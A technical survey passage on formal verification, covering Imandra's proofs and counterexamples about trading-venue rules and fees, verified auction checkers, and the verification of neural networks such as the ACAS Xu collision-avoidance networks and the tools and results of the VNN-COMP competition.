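The counterexample consists of three orders that can all trade at a price of 10.0. Two are conditional indications, which express interest in trading but do not bind the trader until the venue invites a firm order.

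| Order | Kind | Time of arrival | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary order | 237 | any |
| 2 | conditional indication | 237 | larger than order 3 |
| 3 | conditional indication | 236 | smaller than order 2 |

Three rules in the filing then produce a circle:

- Order 1 outranks order 2. They have the same price and time, and in that case ordinary orders go ahead of conditional indications.
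- Order 2 outranks order 3. Both are conditional indications at the same price, and the next criterion for those is quantity.
- Order 3 outranks order 1. They have the same price, and order 3 arrived first.

No list of these three orders can respect all three comparisons, so the list a program produces depends on details outside the rules. Suppose a program builds the book by placing each new order directly ahead of the first order it outranks, or at the end if it outranks none. Processing the orders in the sequence 1, 2, 3 gives the list 3, 1, 2. The sequence 2, 3, 1 gives 1, 2, 3, and the sequence 3, 1, 2 gives 2, 3, 1. Any of the three orders can therefore come first, and a customer cannot predict which one will from the rules alone.

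Lin and colleagues later described this as a counterexample from a real-world trading venue, but it comes from a model of the venue's published rules. Ignatovich and Passmore call the filing ambiguous. They did not consult UBS and had no knowledge of the software. The sentence about quantity describes the sequence in which the venue sends invitations to traders with conditional indications. If the venue applied that rule only to invitations, and sorted its book by price and time, there would be no circle. The software would then be sound and the filing merely unclear, which is still a fault in a document meant to tell a regulator how the venue works.

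Another counterexample from the same model was harmless. The goal was to prove that if two orders are alike in arrival time, quantity and trading restrictions, the one with the more aggressive price trades first. Imandra found a case where it does not. UBS let clients choose a setting that stops an order pegged to the middle of the market from trading when its price limit falls short of the middle. An order with that setting can wait while a less aggressive one trades. Because the client asked for this, the venue was working correctly and the goal needed another precondition.

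### Order expiry during an auction

Exchanges also run auctions, in which orders collect for a while and then trade together in what is called the uncrossing. A trader can give an order an expiry time, which may fall while an auction is collecting orders. Under the London Stock Exchange's rules, such an order stays active until the uncrossing has finished, so that it can take part.

Lin and colleagues analyse a model of this rule that a language model had translated into IML. The model moves forward one tick at a time. At each tick it first checks whether the order should expire and then whether the auction should end. It contains two features that look reasonable on their own:

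- **Protection for expiring orders.** During an auction, an order cannot expire until at least one tick after the scheduled uncrossing.
- **Extension for market orders.** If market orders would be left over, the venue delays the uncrossing by an extension period.

The verification goal is that an order never expires in the same tick as an uncrossing. Imandra refuted it with a counterexample that starts at time 2699. The uncrossing and the order's expiry are both due at 2700, some market orders are left over, and the extension period is 1.

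| Time | Expiry check | Auction check |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | The protection moves expiry to 2701, so the order stays. | The extension moves the uncrossing to 2701, so the auction continues. |
| 2701 | The order expires. | The uncrossing takes place. |

The model checks expiry first, so the order disappears just before the auction in which it was entitled to trade. The protection counts from the *scheduled* uncrossing, and its programmer did not allow for another feature that could move the actual uncrossing. Thorough tests of each feature on its own could miss this, because the fault occurs only when an expiring order, leftover market orders and the right timing coincide.

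Lin and colleagues state that Imandra had extended the London Stock Exchange's specification for this example, and the code labels the data for leftover market orders as part of an extended state. The example shows how two features can interact. It is not a reported fault in the exchange, and nothing in it suggests that a real order ever vanished this way.

The goal is also narrower than the exchange's rule. With an extension period of 2, the same order expires at 2701 and the uncrossing happens at 2702. The trader again loses the right to take part, but the two events fall in different ticks, so this run does not violate the goal. A goal closer to the rule would be that no order expires while an auction is still collecting orders. One repair is to make the program skip the expiry check until the auction is over. An overdue order would then expire on the first tick after the uncrossing, however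 long the extension.

### Fees, and the prose around a proof

The London Stock Exchange's price list is closer in size to the discount rule. The exchange charges a percentage of the value of each trade, with a minimum. Percentages this small are usually given in basis points (bp), where 1bp is a hundredth of one percent. At the standard rate of 0.45bp with a minimum of £0.11,

fee = the larger of (0.000045 × value) and £0.11

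The charge on a £1,000 trade works out at £0.045, which is below the minimum, so the trader pays £0.11. The minimum applies only to trades below about £2,444.44 (£0.11 ÷ 0.000045).

| Value of trade | Calculated fee | Fee charged | Fee as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £0.045 | £0.11 | 1.1bp |
| £2,444.44 | £0.11 | £0.11 | 0.45bp |
| £10,000 | £0.45 | £0.45 | 0.45bp |

Another pricing plan has a lower rate (0.15bp) and a lower minimum (5p). Its crossover is higher, at £3,333.33, so the minimum applies to more small trades.

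The full model adds a 0.25bp surcharge for hidden orders and allows negative rates, which are rebates for firms that supply liquidity. Region decomposition divides the fee function into six cases, three for hidden orders and the same three for other orders: the rate is negative and the minimum does not apply, the rate is zero or more and the minimum is larger than the calculated fee, or the rate is zero or more and the calculated fee is larger. The table of cases makes some combinations easy to notice, such as a firm with a 0.15bp rebate that pays 0.10bp when it places a large hidden order.

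Imandra proved two properties of the model. The first is that an order which must trade immediately or be cancelled costs exactly £0.01 more than an otherwise identical order that stays open for the day. The second is that the fee is zero if the rate and the minimum are both zero. Both theorems are modest, but a firm that sends millions of orders could reasonably want them.

In describing the £1,000 trade, Lin and colleagues give an effective rate of 11bp and call it 24 times the stated rate. Both figures are ten times too large; the correct ones are 1.1bp and about 2.4 times. Neither theorem mentions an effective rate, so the mistake does not affect them, and proving them could not have exposed it. A machine-checked proof does not make the prose around it more reliable. If someone defined the effective rate in IML as the fee divided by the value and stated the 11bp figure as a goal, Imandra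 would refute it.

Lin and colleagues also claim slightly more for the zero-fee theorem than it proves. They say it rules out accidental charges from floating-point errors, the small rounding errors that computers make with decimals, but the theorem is about real numbers, which have no rounding. This makes no difference here, because a computer also gets zero when it multiplies an ordinary number by zero. For a fee of 0.45bp, however, a proof about real numbers would not show whether the program rounds to the right penny.

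### Who uses Imandra

Most public information about Imandra's customers comes from the company. The fullest account is *Financial Compliance with Automated Reasoning*, a success story published by the community behind OCaml, the programming language Imandra is written in. It reports that in 2017 Imandra modelled the auction book of SIGMA X MTF, a Goldman Sachs trading venue, and proved properties about its fairness and correctness. According to the account, Goldman Sachs runs the verified models alongside its live systems to check trades as they happen. The account also names Citi, the US Navy and the US defence research agency DARPA as users, but does not quote any of them or list the properties proved.

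According to a 2019 abstract for a talk about Imandra at ICFP, an academic conference on functional programming, Goldman Sachs "is now public" about using the tool to design and audit some of its most complex trading algorithms. A statement from Goldman itself would be stronger evidence. *Imandra Explains “Black-Box” Financial Algos* (Basar, 2019) quotes an Imandra engineer on a different use, in which banks show clients why an algorithm made particular trading decisions.

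A-Team Insight's *Imandra Brings AI-Powered Automated Reasoning and Digital Twin Technology*, a short item in a trade publication, contains the largest claim, that an Imandra product "oversees technology responsible for about 25% of all European equities trading". The item does not name an exchange or explain the calculation. Even if the figure is right, it measures the trading on venues that use the product in some way. A venue that used it only to test message formats, and proved nothing about how it matches orders, could still count towards the 25%.

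Large banks and exchanges probably use Imandra, since the company has publicly named some of them for years. There is no public record of how much they have proved, or how many faults the proofs uncovered before customers lost money. Trading firms have good reasons to keep this private, but it means outsiders have to judge the method mainly by worked examples that the company chose.

Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, describes the company's full process in four stages: build a model, verify it against goals taken from regulations, generate tests to compare the live system with it, and audit the live system's behaviour for deviations. The last two stages are there because the running software can differ from the model. Imandra also urged the SEC to use formal verification when the trading venue IEX applied to become an exchange, because much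 of the public comment on the fairness of IEX's algorithms was speculation.

**Robots, drones and other machines.** There is little public evidence of Imandra's work on autonomous systems with hand-written rules. Passmore's talk mentions self-driving cars and robotics as subjects of online examples. OCaml's account mentions drone controllers once, as a kind of system that needs similar tools, and says only that DARPA and the Navy use Imandra for "critical infrastructure verification". Neither source gives a specification, a proved property or a fault found for a machine in use. Imandra might easily handle the logic of such a controller, since a rule such as "return to base if the battery is below 20%" is no harder to analyse than a fee schedule. But a drone also has to deal with wind, worn parts and faulty sensors, and nobody has a rulebook for these like an exchange's.

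### Auctions verified by other researchers

Researchers with no stake in Imandra have verified trading rules with other tools and published their definitions and proofs. In *Formal verification of trading in financial markets*, Sarswat and Singh (2019) used the proof assistant Rocq to define what a regulator expects of an auction and prove that matching procedures satisfy it. Their work dealt mainly with orders for a single unit. In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) extended it to orders of any size, with about 9,000 lines of definitions and proofs.

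Many exchanges use call auctions at the start of the day to set an opening price. These auctions cannot always have all the properties regulators want. Suppose two buyers are willing to pay up to 10 and 6, two sellers want at least 8 and 5, and each trades one unit. If each pair can have its own price, both units can trade, with the first buyer paying the first seller 8 and the second buyer paying the second seller 5. If everyone must trade at one price, only one unit can trade, because at most one seller is willing at any price up to 6 and at most one buyer is willing above 6. In such cases, an exchange has to choose between the largest volume and a uniform price.

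Opening auctions require a uniform price, the largest volume possible at a uniform price, and fairness. A result is fair if no order trades while a more competitive one on the same side is not completely filled. Garg and colleagues prove that these requirements determine how much of each order trades. To see why, suppose two fair results have the same total volume, but one buyer, Ann, gets more in the first than in the second. Then some other buyer, Bob, must get more in the second. If Ann's order is more competitive, the second result is unfair, because Bob traded while Ann still had more to buy. If Bob's is more competitive, the first result is unfair for the same reason.

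This theorem makes it possible to check an exchange without seeing its software. The checker runs a verified program on the orders the exchange received and compares the resulting quantities with those the exchange reported. If any order differs, the exchange's result broke one of the requirements or its records are wrong. Garg and colleagues tried this on one day's data for the 100 largest stocks on a real exchange. The checker accepted 97. In each of the three it flagged, the exchange had not matched a market order to sell, and the records contained an update to the order with exactly the auction's final price and time. No trader could plausibly have sent that update, so the researchers suspect that the exchange's own system generated it under a rule they did not know about. The checker showed that the records disagreed with the specification, but people had to work out whether the exchange,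 its records or the specification was at fault.

Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, had already done the same for continuous trading, in which the venue tries to match each order as it arrives. They use three properties:

- **Positive spread.** No two orders left waiting could trade with each other.
- **Price-time priority.** A waiting order trades only if every more competitive waiting order on its side has been completely filled.
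- **Conservation.** The venue never loses, invents or alters an order.

Any two procedures with these properties produce the same trades between each buyer and seller and leave the same orders waiting, though the exact prices may differ within the range both sides accept. Apart from such details, the three properties completely specify this kind of trading, so any further requirement would either follow from them or contradict them. On records from a real exchange, the checker found no mismatch among about 16,000 instructions for one stock. Among about 15,000 for a second stock, it found an instruction to delete an order that appeared before the order itself. Both runs together took less than a second. *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024), a later paper by the same two researchers, gives a faster verified program.

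*Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework* (2019), by Cervesato, Khan and colleagues, instead specifies a continuous trading system in linear logic. This logic treats a fact as a resource that disappears when a rule uses it, much as an order disappears from the book when it trades. The paper shows that the system never leaves a buyer and a seller waiting at prices that would let them trade, which is the first of Garg and Sarswat's three properties.

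Imandra's proofs cover every possible sequence of orders in a model, but the model may not describe the live system. The checkers examine what the live system did, but only on the days for which someone supplies the records. Ignatovich and Passmore argued that design flaws are nearly impossible to find in trading data. That may be right for a bias towards certain clients, but the three flagged stocks suggest that the claim is too strong where a regulator has the complete list of orders and a specification that allows only one answer. Writing such a specification is the difficult part. Garg and Sarswat's does not directly cover iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, or the different priority rules of the New York Stock Exchange.

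### Following the rules and keeping markets stable

All these results concern whether a system follows its rules. Price-time priority, for example, depends on the times that the venue records, and a firm with a faster connection gets earlier times. Proving that the venue respects those times does not show whether this advantage is fair.

Flash crashes are even harder to rule out by verification. Passmore describes them as systemic events in which trading algorithms depend on one another, and gives the example of May 2010, when about a trillion dollars of market value vanished. Suppose two firms each run a program that sells 100 shares whenever the price has fallen by a dollar since its last sale, and that each sale pushes the price down by another dollar. Even if both programs are proved to obey a limit of 100 shares per order, and the exchange is proved to match every order correctly, a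 single outside sale is enough to start a fall that continues until the programs run out of shares. The proofs remain valid during the fall because they don't cover how the price changes over time.

In principle, a verifier could analyse the programs and the exchange together. Ignatovich and Passmore proposed this in 2015, with regulators testing models of trading strategies against one another to find the constraints that would prevent a crash. Such an analysis needs firms' secret strategies and a model of how prices respond to trades, which no rulebook contains. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that applications of automated reasoning to such interacting systems still hardly go beyond simple examples and proofs of concept. Simulation remains the most common method, but like testing, it covers only the cases that someone runs.

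## Proving that a trained neural network behaves within bounds

People can set limits on a trained neural network's output and try to prove that it stays within them, even though the network has no rulebook like a stock exchange's. The claim that a given network maps every input in one specified set to an output in another is called a reachability property. It has the same form as the goals about the discount rule, with the network in place of the program.

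### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for an aircraft's computer, and then trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks as having 300 ReLU nodes in six layers, with five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system issues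 the advice with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The first concerns a slow aircraft a long way off:

**if the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away (about 17 km) and flies at 60 feet per second or less, and one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500**

This is weaker than a guarantee against needless turns. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and "strong left" scores 1,300, the property holds and the system still orders a strong left turn. Ruling that out would require a property that compares the scores with one another. The property does, however, cover a whole region of situations that a pilot could describe.

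### Four versions of robustness

Nobody can describe the set of images that show a stop sign in this way. People who verify image classifiers usually start from one image and ask whether small changes to it can change the answer. Several definitions of this robustness are in use, and a network small enough to check by hand shows how they differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

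z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ − x₁

y = 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

Suppose the answer is "yes" if y is above 0 and "no" otherwise. The table shows two starting points where the answer is "yes". Each input can change by up to ε = 0.1.

| Version | Requirement for every allowed change | Around (0, 1) | Around (0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | the answer stays the same | holds | fails |
| Standard | y changes by at most δ = 0.5 | holds | holds |
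| Lipschitz | y changes by at most L = 5 times the largest change in an input | holds | holds |
| Approximate classification | the score for the original answer, here y, stays at or above 0.6 | fails | fails |

Near both points x₂ is larger than x₁, so y = x₂ − 4x₁. Around (0, 1), y can fall from 1 to 0.5, which is still a "yes" but a less confident one. Around (0.2, 0.9), y can fall from 0.1 to −0.4. The drop is again 0.5, so the standard version holds, but the answer changes to "no". With a stricter δ of 0.3, the standard version would fail at (0, 1) too, although the answer there stays "yes".

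The Lipschitz version is the strictest about very small changes. If it holds with L = 5, the standard version must hold with δ = 0.5, since no input moves by more than 0.1. But the standard version can hold when the Lipschitz version fails. For example, a network's output might jump by 0.4 when an input moves by 0.01, and then stay flat. That satisfies the standard version, but the Lipschitz version allows a change of only 0.05.

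Most verification of image classifiers checks classification robustness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for multiple classes using a margin, which is the score of the network's original label minus the highest score of any other label. The margin must stay above zero for every image whose pixel values are all within ε of the original's. An ε of 1/255 lets each colour value change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

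### Bounding the small network

A verifier might be asked to prove that y is at most 1.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1. The bound holds because y never exceeds 1, but the verifier has to prove it without trying every point.

The method that requires the least computation is to pass intervals through the network. Since z₁ lies between 0 and 3 and z₂ between −1 and 1, ReLU(z₂) is at most 1 and ReLU(z₁) is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the goal, because it combines the largest z₂, which occurs at (0, 1), with the smallest z₁, which occurs at (0, 0), and no single input produces both.

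Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. The only obstacle is ReLU(z₂), which bends at zero. On the range from −1 to 1, its graph never rises above the straight line (z₂ + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. With that line in place of the ReLU,

y ≤ (z₂ + 1) − z₁ = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1

This proves the goal, and the bound is exact, since y equals 1 at (0, 1).

Case splitting removes the bend. If z₂ is at least 0, then y = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1. If z₂ is negative, then y = −2x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0. The upper bound is therefore 1 again. A verifier can also split the inputs. Intervals give y at most 1 when x₂ is at most 0.5, and y at most 1.5 when x₂ is at least 0.5, so the method that needs the least computation can succeed after a single split.

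Relaxation isn't always exact. Suppose the goal is to prove that y is at most 0.25 whenever x₁ is at least 0.2. The range of z₂ is now −1 to 0.8, the upper line becomes (4/9)(z₂ + 1), and the best upper bound it gives on y is about 0.31, which is too high to prove the goal. The relaxation reaches this bound at (0.2, 0), but the network's actual output there is −0.4, so the point isn't a counterexample. Splitting into two cases by the sign of z₂ gives upper bounds on y of 0.2 and −0.4, which proves the goal.

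### How the real verifiers work

**Reluplex and Marabou** combine case splits with linear programming, which finds a point satisfying a list of linear inequalities or shows that none exists. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex together with the ACAS Xu properties. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. For example, when searching for a point where the small network's y is at least 1.5, it might try the input (0, 0) with ReLU(z₂) set to 0.75, even though z₂ is 0 there and ReLU(z₂) should be too. Reluplex tries to repair such mismatches one at a time, and splits on the sign of z₂ only if repairs keep failing. Here neither case has a solution, so the result is UNSAT. Marabou, its 2019 successor, derives tighter bounds before splitting and accepts more kinds of network.

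**Set-based tools** use abstract interpretation to carry a whole set of values through the network layer by layer. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are boxes skewed by linear maps, and NNV uses star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on movement along those directions. For the small network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) form the set x₁·(2, −1) + x₂·(1, 1) with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. This set is exact, whereas intervals have already lost the information that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. At the bend of a ReLU, the tool can either cut the star in two, which is exact, or enclose the result in a larger star, which is faster.

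**Bound propagation with branch and bound** is the most successful approach today, and α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) is its best-known tool. Ren and colleagues set out the basic loop:

1. Relax every ReLU that can bend, and compute the margin by which the worst relaxed output satisfies the property.
2. If the margin is positive, this case is proved.
3. If it is negative, choose a ReLU, split on the sign of its input, and put both new cases in the queue.
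4. Stop when the queue is empty, which proves the property, or when a case with every sign fixed still has a negative margin, which refutes it.

For the goal with the limit of 0.25, the first margin is about −0.06. Splitting on z₂ gives margins of 0.05 and 0.65, so the loop ends after three computations.

The α in the tool's name stands for slopes the tool can tune. The upper line over a ReLU is fixed, but any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. In the small network, α = 1 gives a lower bound on y of −4, while α = 0 gives −3, which is exact. The tool searches for good slopes throughout a network by gradient ascent. The β part accounts for the sign assumptions from each split when computing the bounds. These calculations suit graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

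Ren and colleagues save time by making several splits before they compute a new margin. This works because margins usually improve at every split. In four of the five networks they studied, margins improved without ever getting worse along more than 97% of the paths through the tree of cases. On 500 problems, their method cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

### Why the cost can explode

Tumlin and colleagues attribute the heavy computation in exact analysis to unstable nodes, whose input can be either positive or negative. The small network has one, z₂, so it has two cases. Each additional unstable node can double the number of cases. If all 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers finish because many nodes are stable on the inputs being checked and because one good bound can rule out a huge number of cases at once, but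 neither is guaranteed.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, as does a set of test problems in the 2026 competition. Solving a puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the node ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. For "not c", 1 − c replaces c. One output subtracts all these nodes from 1, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is false. A second output adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each variable is 0 or 1. An input therefore solves the puzzle if the first output is 1 and the second is 0.

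A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, and networks trained for practical use are often much easier to verify than networks that encode such puzzles.

### What the tools can verify now

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of the state of the art. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools on the 16 main sets of problems.

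It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools on 24 main sets. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Time limit for each | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
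| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification times for the ACAS Xu problems originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit.

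The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It settled 46% of the problems but found only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total.

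A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The overall 94% depends on which problems people submitted, and submitters often remove the easiest ones. A more systematic test used all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of images overall and 14% for the worst network.

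Training of this kind also lowers accuracy. At an ε of 2/255, one of the six networks labelled 84% of images correctly, and was both correct and provably robust on 66% of all images. For the same design at 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

On the classifiers with 100 classes in 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems received both verdicts. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice. When they required counterexamples to hold exactly on their own machines, they counted no NNV errors across the main problems. When they allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding, they counted 19. NNV's entry included a sampling mode with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of its "proofs". In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on a new selection of images.

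NeuralSAT, another tool based on case splits, settled 89% of the sentence problems in 2026 but scored zero on that set because its 86 wrong answers outweighed the right ones.

### New questions to ask

The competition's tools read their questions in a shared format called VNN-LIB. As with an SMT solver, each question describes a counterexample. In version 2.0, the question for the small network looks roughly like this:

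```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with the first version of VNN-LIB. It had no official grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. It had no way to specify whether a network's numbers were ideal real numbers or the rounded ones computers use. It lacked a mathematical definition of what a question meant, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered it correctly. Version 2.0 supplies all three, and its designers checked the definitions in the proof assistant Agda.

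The first version also limited each question to one run of one network. This ruled out questions about monotonicity, the property that raising a certain input never lowers the output, because a counterexample consists of two inputs. In the small network, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.5 while x₁ stays at 1 lowers y from −2 to −2.5. People used to get around the restriction by merging two copies of the network into one file, but then the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Version 2.0 lets a question refer to several networks, several runs, and a network's hidden layers. The new problems in 2026 included 50 on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted all 50.

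NNV3, the latest version of NNV, can also verify networks that process video or graphs such as power grids. It can check that changing a sensitive attribute, such as a loan applicant's sex, never changes a prediction. It can also prove that a decision stays the same despite small errors in the network's weights, which occur when the weights are stored with fewer digits to compress the network. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with errors in one layer of the size that 8-bit storage causes. NNV3 proved that the answer would not change for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The analysis is approximate, so the answers for the other 31 may not change either.

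### Statistical guarantees

Some methods can handle larger networks because they give up certainty. NNV3's probabilistic mode runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical technique, to calculate a range that will contain the output for a stated share of inputs drawn in the same way. The computation required depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its internal structure. Tumlin and colleagues use this mode for networks that outline organs in medical images, which are too large for exact analysis.

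A statistical guarantee, which covers most inputs, is much weaker than one that covers all of them. It is more useful against random noise than against an attacker, who can choose the input. In the small network, y exceeds 0.9 only in a thin triangle that covers 1/800 of the input square, next to the point (0, 1). The claim that y is at most 0.9 therefore holds for about 99.9% of random inputs, but an attacker can violate it by choosing (0, 1).

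Randomised smoothing offers a different kind of guarantee, which does hold against attackers. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

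R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The theorem itself is certain, but p has to be estimated from samples, so users accept a small chance, often 0.1%, that the estimate is too high and the certificate is wrong. The certificate also covers only the noisy vote, so someone who deploys the original network alone gets no guarantee from it.

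Sampling without such a theorem can produce many wrong verdicts. SobolBox, a competition entry that searches for extreme outputs from a spread of sample points, reported in 2025 that 795 of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers held. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at least 362 of those 795 verdicts were wrong.

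### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. A ReLU network becomes linear once the sign of each neuron's input is fixed, but a transformer does not, because its attention layers multiply values together and apply exponentials. A verifier has to enclose each curve between straight lines, and the approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

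The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. To make verification feasible, their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks sort small pictures into ten classes and are right about 60% of the time. When each colour value could change by up to one step, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 pictures.

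A less successful tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. No other tool contradicted it, but the test was unlikely to expose a mistake because its creators had removed every picture for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT proved only one of 50 true claims about the logic-puzzle networks, and the organisers counted ten errors against it on other problems. Without an independent check of the extra 77 proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

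The competition's closest examples to language models are two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden nodes then classifies the list. To create a problem, the submitters generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. A proof shows that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

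*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that the researchers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 16,777,216 lists. A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the network works: it attends mainly to the largest number, then copies that number to the output. The proof bounds how much smaller numbers can interfere with this attention and checks that the correct answer still scores highest. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but the loss was smaller when the explanation of the network was more accurate. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for, because a worst-case proof has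 to assume that all these small errors add up.

These results are far from applying to current language models. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. A faster verifier would help with the difference in size, but it would still need a formal definition of the property to check, and "does not help anyone build a weapon" has no formula the way a pixel limit or the largest number in a list does.

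### What local robustness leaves out

A network that answers "no" to every input is useless, yet it satisfies all four versions of robustness, provided its score for "no" is high enough. A trained network can also be robust on images it labels wrongly. Ren and colleagues' definition requires only that nearby images get the same label the network gave the original image. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier can prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but someone has to supply the correct labels.

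Local robustness also covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With an ε of 8/255, the region around one picture contains less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of all possible pictures, and checking 10,000 test pictures barely increases that share. This fraction overstates the problem because nearly all possible pictures are meaningless noise, but the region also excludes realistic pictures. The same car seen from a metre further away lies outside it, because moving the camera changes many pixels by a large amount.

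One set of problems in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object indoors when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved this for 93 of 100 cases. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, and the camera on a moving robot would move further than that.

The ACAS Xu properties avoid much of this difficulty because they cover every distance and speed in a range, without starting from an example. This works because the network has only five inputs, and each has a clear meaning, such as distance or speed. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and no range of values for any one of them can specify that an image contains a pedestrian.

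## Reasoning about neural networks inside a theorem prover

Specialised verifiers check one network at a time and have to start again if it is retrained. General theorem provers can also prove structural properties, which hold for every network with a certain architecture or certain kinds of weights. *CheckINN*, a paper on Imandra's neural network library, describes attempts at both kinds of proof. The structural proof needed little help from the developers. Imandra produced answers about the ACAS Xu networks, the collision-avoidance benchmark, only after the developers removed most of the weights.

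### A theorem about networks of any size

Their structural theorem concerns monotonicity:

**if all weights, biases and inputs are at least 0, then raising the inputs never lowers any output**

It covers fully connected networks, in which every node receives every output of the previous layer, with any number of layers and nodes. The proof is an induction on the list of layers. With no layers left, there is nothing to prove beyond the assumption about the inputs. Otherwise, Imandra may assume the claim for all the layers after the first, and has to show that the first layer's outputs are suitable inputs for them. This took two lemmas:

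- If a layer's weights, biases and inputs are all non-negative, so are its outputs.
- In such a layer, raising the inputs never lowers the outputs.

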